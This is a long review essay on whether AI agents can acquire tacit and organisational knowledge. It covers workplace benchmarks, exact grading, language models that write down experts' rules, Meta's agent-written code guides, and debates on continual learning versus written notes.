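Seven of the eight correct runs in the middle row were on one question, about a deal whose amount differs between two sales systems. A field in one system identifies the other as the authoritative source, and Fable 5.1 found it in all six of its runs. The clues in the other two questions are subtler. One asks which of several renewal offers a customer signed, and only one offer was still open on the day of the signing. The other depends on noticing that one of two roadmap projects stopped changing on a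 certain date. Each of the 12 agents tried each of these two questions three times, and only one of the 72 runs was correct.

The four agents that used Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra averaged 7 to 17 tool calls on these two questions and 17 to 109 on the other six. None of them declined to answer either of the two. They probably found a plausible record and stopped looking, but nobody can check which records they chose because the researchers did not save the wrong answers.

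Nobody has measured how well people answer the eight questions from the same records either. An employee would usually know which roadmap is live without deducing it from dates, but a newcomer who lacked that knowledge might also fail. The results come from one generated company, and with 24 runs the best agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 55% to 88%. The planted remarks are artificial too, because the rest of the call never refers to them. A real promise might be easier to find if people discussed it at length, or harder if nobody stated it so exactly.

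Each of these hidden facts would fit on a short line in an instruction file. A line naming the authoritative sales system would help with every deal on which the two systems disagree. A line about Dovewood's discount would help with one customer, and the employee who promised it may be the only person who could write that line. Eon's researchers propose giving agents a written store of such facts and measuring how much it helps. The store would probably help most with the similar records, where one line covers many cases and searching worked worst.

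### Asking colleagues who each know a part

Incognita tests whether an agent can get help from people when it doesn't know who can provide it. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) used 18 retail customer-service tasks from an older benchmark under three arrangements, without changing the tasks or the standard for success.

- With direct access, the agent has all the tools it needs and asks only the customer for information.
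- With one intermediary, a colleague called Vega has all the tools, and the agent knows this.
- With six role-holders, each colleague has some of the tools. Nobody tells the agent who can do what, and a colleague who can't help never suggests someone else.

Four OpenAI models attempted each task three times under each arrangement. Average success was 83% with direct access, 74% with one intermediary and 45% with six role-holders. Hsu and Lu had decided in advance to focus on the comparison between one intermediary and six role-holders.

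| Model | Fall in success (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 46 to 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 16 to 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | −11 to 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | −9 to 32 |

The fall is clear for the two older models. For the two newer ones, the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 30 points. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which might lose even less, but 18 tasks are too few to establish a trend.

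The agents failed in 118 of the 216 runs with six role-holders. In most of these failures (72), the agent approached the colleague who held a fact it needed but never obtained the fact. In another 12, it never approached that colleague. In the 72 runs, the agent may have asked a poor question, or the language model playing the colleague may have given a poor answer. It is not clear from the records which happened.

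Splitting up the roles also changed several other conditions, including the number of colleagues and whether the agent had a list of what each one could do, so Hsu and Lu cannot separate the effects. Real colleagues often say "I don't know, but she would", so the ban on referrals probably makes the test harder than getting answers in an ordinary office. The test is also easier in one way, because no colleague fears losing income or status by answering, unlike the sales representatives who entered their leads late.

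If an agent at the invented online shop asked who approves changes to invoice data, it would probably hear the official answer, the head of engineering, even if someone else approves them in practice. In Incognita, official and actual authority never differ, because the colleague with the right tool is always the one who can act.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a task can be hard. Technical difficulty is how hard the task is for someone who already has the goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find these things, reconcile them or get them from other people.

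Their example is working out employees' official service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources may conflict or be confidential. By contrast, solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally simple.

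Incognita offers some evidence that a model's ability to do a task with direct access does not guarantee its ability to do it with role-holders. With direct access, the four models' success rates were within 10 points of each other, too close to rank the models reliably. With six role-holders, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 13% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65%.

Barres and colleagues surveyed 522 prominent benchmarks taken from industry indices, leading conferences and AI companies' own model reports. They looked for six organisational conditions: dependence on other people's activities, scattered or conflicting information, limits on authority, timing, differing incentives and changing circumstances. The second is the problem Hayek described for whole economies. Only 118 benchmarks, or 23%, were described as including at least one of these conditions. The share rose from 1 of 49 benchmarks published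 before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026.

Two of the 522 included tacit knowledge, which the survey defined strictly as knowledge that even its holder cannot readily put into words. Four required knowledge held by colleagues. Of the 27 that involved authority, none included someone with effective control but no official right to decide, which is the accountant's position at the shop. The survey also covered 523 conference benchmarks chosen because they seemed organisational or used games, but even of these, only 15 included tacit knowledge.

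Claude Opus 5.5 coded the benchmarks from the papers that describe them, not from the tasks themselves, so it may have missed things that a benchmark tests but its paper doesn't mention. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels for claimed conditions agreed, but the model could have made the same mistake both times. Some of the researchers work for Mercor, which builds benchmarks and could benefit from a finding that existing ones fall short. But the coding found so few benchmarks that include tacit knowledge that the true number would probably still be low even if it had missed several.

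### What finding and asking leave out

Era by Eon and Incognita both test knowledge that Collins would call relational, because people could state all of it. The promise to Dovewood is a spoken sentence, and the role-holders' knowledge consists of database entries and the rules of their jobs. A perfect score on both benchmarks would show that an agent can investigate and ask questions, but not that it could judge a clean-up as the shop's senior engineer does.

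Agents in real teams face less definite standards. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) reports that one agent misunderstood unstated norms and its colleagues lost time correcting the results. The agent assumed that everyone in the organisation took part in the workflow, so it treated an executive as someone who handles routine requests. A benchmark could easily include a rule about whom to contact. A participant in the study also wanted an agent that could follow the team leaders' private chat and use discretion about what to repeat elsewhere. Discretion would be much harder to test, because people would first have to agree on what a discreet agent should say.

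### Why exact grading favours facts that can be stated

An exact grader compares the agent's answer with a key, so the benchmark's designers need to know the answer before the agent starts. The easiest way to be sure of the answer is to invent a fact and then hide it. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, recommend this method because it makes answers easy to check and impossible to derive from the task alone. For instance, a fictional organisation divides by 235 where most people would use 240. Across 15 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its runs when given a short text containing the private conventions and none without it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that success shows an agent can apply conventions it has been given, not that it has professional competence.

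Designers who start from real problems often have to change or discard them. For *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had asked online. Most had no fixed answer, so annotators rewrote the open questions as closed ones that a program could grade by matching text. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) notes that when its designers could not build an exact grader, the task usually lacked a reproducible finding, suitable background information or a narrow enough range of answers. Exact grading also marked some valid conclusions wrong because the designers had not anticipated them. These choices make scores more reliable, but they exclude cases in which a professional has to decide what counts as a good answer.

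Even when a task survives this filtering, its tests may check only part of the work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, a program could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task was to upload a list of users, and a script that scrambled all their email addresses passed all six tests. Hua and colleagues were able to fix this with one extra check because they had the correct list to compare against.

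### Grading by verdict when nobody can state the rule

When nobody can state the rule, a benchmark can use people's decisions as its answer key. At the shop, these would be the senior engineer's verdicts on past clean-ups. This works well for testing whether an agent can predict her decisions on old changes, but less well when the agent has to write its own change, because she would have to review each new attempt. Another reviewer might also disagree with her. Such a test would be slower and less repeatable than comparing three values with a stored answer.

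Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used existing human decisions to estimate how much of a judgement written criteria can capture. Their 42 tasks include predicting which software changes a project accepted, which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. They predicted the decisions in three ways: with programs that check features of the text, with programs plus written criteria that a language model applies, and with a model trained directly on the texts and decisions.

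They scored each method by how often it ranks a chosen item above one that people did not choose, so guessing scores 0.5. If C is the score with programs and written criteria, and F the score of the trained model, the share of predictable judgement that the criteria miss is

gap = (F − C) / (F − 0.5)

For example, if F were 0.75 and C were 0.70, the gap would be 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The measured gaps ranged from 8% to 28% across the software tasks and from 8% to 26% in mathematics. The largest gaps were in creative writing and peer review. Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in a decision, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 across 28 tasks).

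Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gaps are tacit knowledge. Language models proposed and applied the criteria, so a gap may contain things an experienced person could have stated. The trained model may also have used clues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a text. The researchers removed many such clues and estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add, and the gaps remained.

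The method needs data on many past decisions. Spangher and colleagues had tens of thousands of software changes from many projects, so their results describe what maintainers in general accept. The shop could run the same comparison on one reviewer's past decisions, but with only a few hundred, it would struggle to tell an unstated standard from chance.

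## Using language models to write down what experts do

Experts may leave records of decisions they cannot explain. A language model can read hundreds of these records and describe a pattern in them. If the description is good, it matters much less that the expert could not have written it. At the invented online shop, a model could compare the clean-ups that the senior engineer accepted with those she sent back, then draft the rule she has never managed to state.

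### Guidance drawn from teachers' replies

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on maths tutoring. It used 700 text conversations from real online lessons, taken from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each conversation ends with a mistake by a child in the first to fifth grade. The data include the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given.

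Wang and colleagues had also used cognitive task analysis, asking teachers to explain their choices. Two teachers rewrote novices' replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Each step has 7 to 11 options, such as "careless" for the error or "Provide a hint" for the strategy. Two more teachers then checked that they could use the framework.

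Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the best account that experts could give of their own thinking. They then had GPT-4o write three competing guides to how expert teachers decide on a reply. The model wrote the first from its training alone. It wrote the second after reading 320 conversations that included both the novice's and the teacher's replies. It wrote the third from the same conversations but had to produce three steps, as the teachers had. GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues published their framework, so the model could not have copied it.

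In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes and graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read either one version of a guide, the teachers' framework, or nothing. All of them saw three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o graded these replies for usefulness and care and compared them with a teacher's reply to the same mistake.

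| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Teachers' framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model's guide from training alone | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model's guide from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model's guide from conversations, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-form guide that GPT-4o wrote from conversations did best in both studies. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher with it than with the teachers' framework, and novices' replies scored 0.52 points higher (p < 0.01 for both). Novices who read it scored about as well as the teachers, but the 95% interval for that comparison is wide, from 0.78 points above the teachers to 0.61 below. The type of guidance explained only about 1% of the variation in how far novices fell short, so other factors mattered far more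 to any single reply.

### Checks on the result

A guide based on only one to three conversations gave unstable scores, near or below those of the teachers. Scores rose with more conversations and then levelled off. Cho and colleagues also tried tips for writing tutors. These did worse than the conversation guide even after the researchers replaced the writing terms with mathematical ones, so the content of the guide made a difference.

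The ranking held when another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, regraded the replies. It mostly held when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did every step of the first study, from writing the guides to grading. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' framework beat every guide the model wrote.

Other checks make it less clear that the model had learned much from the teachers' behaviour. The guides that the Claude 4.5 models wrote from conversations did no better than those they wrote from training alone. Their training data ran into 2025, so it might have included the teachers' framework, but the models might equally have learned how to correct a child from the many published texts on teaching.

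General advice from the web also did well. Cho and colleagues took tips on correcting students in any subject from a college's training page for tutors and a university's teaching centre. GPT-4o's overall scores with these tips did not differ significantly from its scores with the conversation guide. The guide scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, while the tips scored at least as high on care. The guide also scored higher overall when GPT-4o could search all 420 of the conversations set aside for training instead of reading 320.

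### What the grades measure

Eight maths tutors with an average of 35 months' experience graded 40 of the replies without knowing how Cho and colleagues had produced them. Their grades had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for care and 0.54 for usefulness. The two sets of grades therefore agreed well on which replies were kind but only moderately on which would help a child learn. Broad agreement across 40 very different replies also doesn't show that GPT-4o can reliably detect a quarter-point difference between two guides.

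The conversation guide's largest gain was on care, where novices who used it scored 0.82 points closer to the teachers than those who used the teachers' framework. The guide and the framework did not differ significantly on usefulness in either study. Much of the guide's advantage may come from reminding novices to be nice, since it includes steps for acknowledging the child's effort at the start and ending with encouragement. About 60% of the replies from novices who read it opened with something like "Good try", compared with 40% of the replies from those who read the guide based on training alone.

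GPT-4o also gave the teachers' replies and its own unguided ones average scores only about 0.04 points apart. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, people saw a much larger gap, with average preference scores of 1.26 for the teachers and 0.54 for unguided GPT-4. The two studies used different models and criteria, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a grader that barely separates experienced teachers from an unguided model may not be measuring much of what the teachers know. Neither study measured whether children learned more.

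### Whether the result supports Polanyi

Cho and colleagues conclude that their findings "reaffirm" Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. This would follow if the teachers had been unable to say what was in the model's guide. But an experienced teacher could surely have described all eight of its steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with praise.

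The teachers had mentioned encouragement, both as a possible strategy and as a possible intention. They may have seen no reason to give it a separate step, because Wang and colleagues had asked them from the start to make the replies more useful and caring. The teachers' framework was also meant to describe the decisions behind a reply so that someone could make them for each new mistake, not to explain the options to a beginner. When GPT-4o had to fit its own guide into three steps, that guide did not perform significantly better than the teachers' framework in either study.

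In a fairer test, researchers would ask teachers to write a page of advice for beginners and compare it with the model's page. They could also show teachers the model's guide and ask whether they recognise their own thinking in it. Without either test, the study shows that these teachers had not said certain things in a useful form, but not that they couldn't.

Polanyi's slogan is compatible with the result if it means only that people may be unable to state what they know. Read that way, it doesn't limit what an instruction file can contain, because someone or something else can write the file. If the slogan means that words cannot capture the knowledge at all, the result is evidence against it, since the guide that helped was a page of ordinary words. In Collins's terms, those words expressed relational tacit knowledge.

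But the guide does not contain the whole skill. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 by having it identify an error and choose a strategy and an intention before replying.

| Who chose the options | Average preference score of GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no framework) | 0.54 |
| Teachers | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 itself | 1.02 |
| Random choice | 0.32 |

The framework helped only when the options chosen from it suited the child. When they were chosen at random, the replies were worse than with no framework. Neither the teachers' framework nor the model's eight steps include a rule for choosing. GPT-4 could already choose well enough when prompted to, so it didn't need such a rule, and the regress that Ryle described stopped there.

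### Meta's guides to its own code

In April 2026 Meta described using agents to document one of its data-processing pipelines, which has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Agents editing this code had often made changes that compiled but were subtly wrong. Meta divided the documentation into more than 50 agent tasks. Two agents mapped the code, eleven read every file, and others wrote, criticised, corrected and tested guides to it. The agents that read the code answered five questions about each part: what it configures, how people usually change it, which non-obvious patterns break it, what it depends on elsewhere, and what "tribal knowledge" its comments contain.

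The work produced 59 files of 25 to 35 lines each, which agents load only when relevant. The files record more than 50 non-obvious patterns. One, which closely resembles the shop's problem with its old status code, is that dozens of values labelled as deprecated must stay in the code because removing them would break compatibility with data in the older format. Another is that two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and anyone who swaps them gets wrong output without an error.

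In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with these files used roughly 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta does not report how often the agents succeeded with and without the files, so they may have found the right code sooner or merely stopped sooner. The guides' quality score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, but the scores came from agents in the same process that revised the guides.

At least some of this knowledge was already in writing, scattered where few people would look for it, although Meta describes it as having existed only in engineers' heads. Meta's agents worked by reading files, and Meta credits the question about comments with the deepest findings. An agent could infer other parts from the code, for example by noticing that one stage of the pipeline produces a field name that a later stage changes. Nobody had stated these things as guidance, but the files contained enough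 evidence for a model to put them into words.

The same process would miss anything that has left no trace in the files, such as the shop's 40,000 old invoices.

### Whether the null results came from familiar code

Meta contrasts its experience with research in which generated instruction files lowered agents' success. It objects that the research used public projects such as Django and matplotlib rather than private code like Meta's, so the files only repeated what the models had already learned in training.

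The objection applies to only half of the best-known study, because Gloaguen and colleagues got the same null result on their 12 lesser-known projects. These projects were not especially small either, averaging 3,337 files, not far below Meta's 4,100.

Gloaguen and colleagues also compared changes developers made before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no consistent difference in how the files affected success. This makes it unlikely that memorised solutions hid a benefit, although a model could still have been trained on an older version of a project's code. Using a stronger model to write the files raised success by 2% on the popular projects but lowered it by 3% on the others.

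Better evidence for Meta's position is that generated files helped slightly once Gloaguen and colleagues had deleted the projects' other documentation. Redundancy therefore did matter, but the files repeated the projects' own documents, not necessarily material the model had memorized. Only about 5% of Meta's pipeline had guides for agents before its effort. If the pipeline's ordinary documentation was just as sparse, it resembled the projects whose documents had been removed.

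Khatri, who also found no effect, does not rule out benefits for larger projects or other languages. Meta's explanation is plausible for private code with few documents. To confirm it, Meta would have to run the same tasks several times with and without the files and check the output for the silent errors it set out to prevent.

Reading the code is also a limited way to find such rules. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on specialised software projects, and it solved only 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on raised that rate by about a fifth. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code raised the rate by only a further 4.8% in relative terms, or roughly one percentage point.

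In one failed task, the agent had to prepare documents for a search system. The project puts each query into a standard template before converting it into numbers, and it must do the same with the stored text so that the two match. The agent left out the template for the stored text. The rule fits in a sentence, and a careful reader could work it out by comparing two parts of the code, but it isn't written down in any one place, and the agent didn't notice that anything was missing.

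### A model that interviews employees

When no file contains a fact, a model may have to ask people for it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, simulated this in companies of 20, 75 or 200 employees, with GPT-4o mini playing every employee. An agent had to describe a data table by asking employees what its columns meant. One employee began with all the facts, which then spread through the company much as an infection does, so other employees knew some or none of them. The agent asked an employee a question, updated its description, scored it and listed the gaps. It then continued the conversation or moved on to someone else, often on an employee's recommendation.

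Zuin and colleagues report that the agent's final description mentioned every column in 94.9% of 864 simulations, which they call "full-knowledge recall". The agent knew the column names before it asked any questions, so the other measures are better evidence of what it learned. A judge model gave the descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own descriptions at 7.43 out of 10, and at 6.75 once it could compare them with the original.

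The simulations are more informative about how to search for knowledge. The agent reached the employee who knew everything in only about 30% of runs, and whether it did had almost no relation to how faithful its description was. It could often piece together an answer from people who each knew a part. The agents in Incognita had much more trouble with this, but their colleagues never referred them to anyone else. In companies of 200 employees, however, the agent made an average of 36 contacts to describe a single table, and real employees might soon tire of this.

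The simulations cannot show whether a model can draw out tacit knowledge. A model had written every fact as text before the interviews began, and each simulated employee had the relevant facts in its prompt. None of them had to put a habit into words or admit to something embarrassing. Zuin and colleagues mention encouraging early results with real employees at their company, Kunumi, but give no figures.

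### Recording where a rule fails

A model that interviews real people could ask for a case in which following a rule went wrong, as Li and Zhao (2026) recommend in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. They argue that organisations give AI systems the standard procedure, while experienced staff also rely on its exceptions and on what past failures have taught them. They divide what the AI systems lack into four gaps, which the billing example can illustrate.

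| Gap | What the written rule lacks | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Where the rule stops working | Removing deprecated code is safe only if no stored record uses it |
| Runtime value | A fact about the case at hand | Whether any invoices still carry `MANUAL_SETTLED` |
| Responsibility | Who has to find or judge that fact | Someone with access to the live database |
| Learning | Whether a failure adjusts a known limit or reveals a new factor | The rival's invoices will show that the meaning of a code matters as well as its presence |

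Li and Zhao give the example of a rule to show empathy before discussing a solution when a customer disputes a price or a refund. This often works when the customer is upset and has not yet asked for anything specific. But a customer who keeps asking for the refund amount may get more frustrated with every sympathetic reply. The two customers need different kinds of response, so the improved rule has the AI system determine, before replying, whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a figure. If it cannot tell, it passes the case to a person, who then knows exactly what to judge, which an instruction to "escalate complex cases" would not specify.

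The failure has to be a real incident, because saying only that the rule fails when its conditions don't hold adds nothing. The same approach might help an interviewer learn more from the shop's senior engineer, whose stated rule is that it depends on what else a change touches. The interviewer could take one clean-up she rejected and a similar one she accepted, then ask which fact would have changed her mind. Li and Zhao suggest that a model can propose such questions and counterexamples, but that people should confirm the incidents and make the claims.

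The method draws on older interviewing techniques, as Li and Zhao acknowledge, and they offer hypotheses but no data on whether it improves anyone's decisions. They do give a useful warning about when to stop collecting exceptions. Suppose that each case independently has the same chance p of revealing a factor that the rule has missed. If T cases in a row reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence

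p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

After 100 cases that reveal nothing new, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 3%. To be equally confident that no more than one case in 5,000 would reveal something new, a team would need about 15,000 such cases in a row, and few teams review that many changes to their billing code.

A quiet period may also mean that people have stopped reporting failures. The Xerox technicians told each other about difficult repairs over lunch, where a story was unlikely to affect anyone's career. A permanent record with names and dates is easier for an AI system to use, but it gives people a reason to leave things out. Li and Zhao suggest keeping such records separate from performance reviews and asking whether each record needs a name. They accept that some expertise is too private, disputed or dependent on the body to write down in full.

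### What leaves no record

A language model can describe what an expert does only if the expert's behaviour has been recorded, with enough similar cases to show a pattern. The tutoring data were unusually good because they showed a novice and an expert responding to the same mistake. Few workplaces record what a beginner would have done in the expert's place. Software teams come closer than most because their version history can show both a rejected change and the revised one that a reviewer accepted.

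The shop could therefore have a model draft the senior engineer's rule from half of her past reviews and test how well the rule predicts the other half. Cho and colleagues measured only whether a guide led to better replies, which it could do without describing how teachers decide. Even a rule that predicts her past reviews might diverge from her judgement later, as Wittgenstein's pupil diverged from his teacher after 1000. The model could invent changes for which two plausible rules give different results and ask her about those.

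Rare situations are harder, because a serious outage every few years gives a model only one or two examples to learn from. For some skills, the record leaves out something important. A film of a colonoscopy shows where the camera went but not how much resistance the surgeon felt. The accountant's veto would hardly show up in the shop's records, because every approval carries the head of engineering's name and most of the changes the accountant would have blocked never reach review.

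## Learning from practice compared with reading notes

A new member of the billing team would learn to predict the senior engineer's reviews by submitting changes and seeing which ones the engineer sent back. An agent whose weights stay fixed can carry that experience into its next session only as text. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that text is a poor substitute for learning from practice and that this keeps AI from doing most office jobs.

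### The saxophone argument

Patel spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to rewrite transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays for his podcast. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. The models did not improve, whereas his human editors, who had also started out imperfect, got better by noticing what worked with the audience and what he liked.

A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes detailed instructions about what went wrong, and gives them to the next pupil, who has never played either. However good the instructions became, no pupil would be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them. Patel thinks people who use language models are in this teacher's position, because they can only keep rewriting the prompt.

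His argument has four premises.

1. Employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice.
2. A model loses what it learns in a session unless someone saves it as text.
3. Text cannot hold enough of what the model learned.
4. Training a model separately for each small part of a job takes too much work to replace learning by practice.

He concluded that models could do many parts of a job but could not work as employees. He expected that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

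The third premise matters most for instruction files, but Patel's own examples only partly support it. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad and he rewrote each paragraph himself. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but by the next session it had lost its sense of his style. However, the model had picked up that sense by reading text, the paragraphs he had rewritten. Saving them and loading them next time might have preserved much of it, even though Patel had never described his preferences.

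His other example is about compaction, in which an agent replaces a long session with a summary to free context space. After compaction, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. A one-sentence comment in the code could have prevented this.

### How far office work resembles playing an instrument

Playing the saxophone depends heavily on what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. A pupil can understand every instruction and still have to train their lips and breathing. Much office work, by contrast, consists of reading, deciding and writing, which a model can do before it sees any notes. Patel's pupils are also all beginners, whereas each session of an agent starts with the same trained model. A closer comparison would be a professional saxophonist who forgets the band every night and reads notes about it every morning.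 The notes could cover the set list and the keys, but perhaps not how to follow the band's drummer.

Patel accepts that software engineering is unusually text-based, and he expected summaries to work worse elsewhere. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a better example. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory. A person can learn the difference from feedback at work. The skill is perceptual and local, so general training may not supply it and a written description may not be enough.

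Other writers were more optimistic about notes than Patel. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that much of the problem was how people used the models, and that they could put far more effort into the tools around the models. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that newer models make better use of the notes they write for themselves. It gives Kimi K2.5 as an example of the older behaviour, because it treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant to the task.

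### How Patel's view has changed

By June 2026, Patel was presenting a stronger reply himself. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considers whether a model could simply keep its first six months at work in its context. If a job produced a hypothetical 30,000 tokens of text a day, 125 working days would produce 3.75 million tokens. That is nearly four times the longest context Anthropic lists, but not hopelessly far from it. A video editor's experience would not fit, because Patel puts video at about a million tokens an hour.

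He also objects to the memory this would require. Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. Training stored far less per token. The model has 16 bits per parameter and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

A model uses about 35 million times as much memory per token for text in its context as for text it was trained on, and a context of a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. Patel concludes that lasting experience has to go into the weights, where compression also helps a learner to generalise. But text takes up that much memory only while the model has it loaded. On a disk, it takes a few bytes per token, so a company could keep every transcript and load only what a task needs. The agent would then have to find the right part, which agents often failed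 to do in Era by Eon.

Patel has changed his forecast more than his diagnosis. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. He also found it very implausible that automated AI researchers who lacked a child's ability to learn could invent a better way to learn. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030 because he now expected AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into one.

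He still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He reports no test of this, but the contrast fits his argument because his editor has to know what he likes, which isn't fully stated in advance the way a mathematical problem is.

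### Agents that keep their own notes

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for improvement through experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it for agents as updating the saved state around the model, the model's weights, or both. By that definition, an agent that keeps useful notes is learning, and experiments can measure how much it learns.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer, so it benefits from remembering what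 it has learned. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of that knowledge false.

A strong model might score well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, if an agent saved 40% of its queries without experience and 55% with it, its gain would be 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

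The simplest system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its complete history, performed best, with a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad that it kept updating. ACE, a system that revises a playbook after every task, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run.

The notepad agent did even worse on absolute scores. It closed 3.5% of the gap between the score of a GPT-5.4 agent with no experience and the maximum score, while the agent with its full history closed 22.3%. One likely reason is that whoever writes a note has to guess which details will matter later. The scores alone don't show how much of the difference came from lost detail and how much from the effort of keeping notes.

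Even with a complete record, agents achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. They often kept an early mistaken belief after feedback contradicted it, and they relied too heavily on the most recent tasks. A sequence of 40 questions is also much shorter than six months in a job, after which a full history would no longer fit in an agent's context.

Notes can also do harm when an agent applies them to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired code over 12 rounds in which several families of task recurred. The agents tested new instructions by running code before saving them. When an agent used one shared memory for every task, an instruction from one family could make it worse at another. Restricting each instruction to its own family, without changing the instructions themselves, raised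 average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

In 27 more comparisons with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than a memory that the agent never updated. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse on average than learning nothing. Sorting lessons by family is easy in a benchmark where the families are known, but the shop's agent would have to decide for itself whether a lesson about invoices also applies to refunds.

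### Training the weights on the job

The systems that Asawa and colleagues describe all kept the model's weights fixed. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) compares learning from practice with reading notes more directly. Using the same model for each benchmark, it tests an agent that has only its current context against agents that rewrite a running summary, retrieve stored notes, or update some of their weights as they work. The tasks include long conversations and searches with several objectives.

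That design isolates the method of remembering, but the setting is very different from a workplace. In one set of tasks, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got so few answers right that the researchers had to filter the tasks before any difference between the methods could appear. The weight updates also build up within a single episode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method would work best for a leading model that spends months in one company.

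Patel describes a method called on-policy self-distillation that could move a session's lessons into the weights.

1. An agent works through a long session and builds up a context full of experience.
2. A copy of the model without that context, the student, attempts a real task.
3. At each token of the attempt, a program compares the student's probabilities with those of the model that has the context, the teacher.
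4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The student gradually learns to act as if it had the context. Nobody has to write a test for the right answer, and the comparison gives feedback on every token rather than a single result at the end. The method also removes the need to reload the record of the session or summarise it. But the student can only copy what the teacher learned from reading that record, including any mistaken beliefs, which agents often picked up in Continual Learning Bench.

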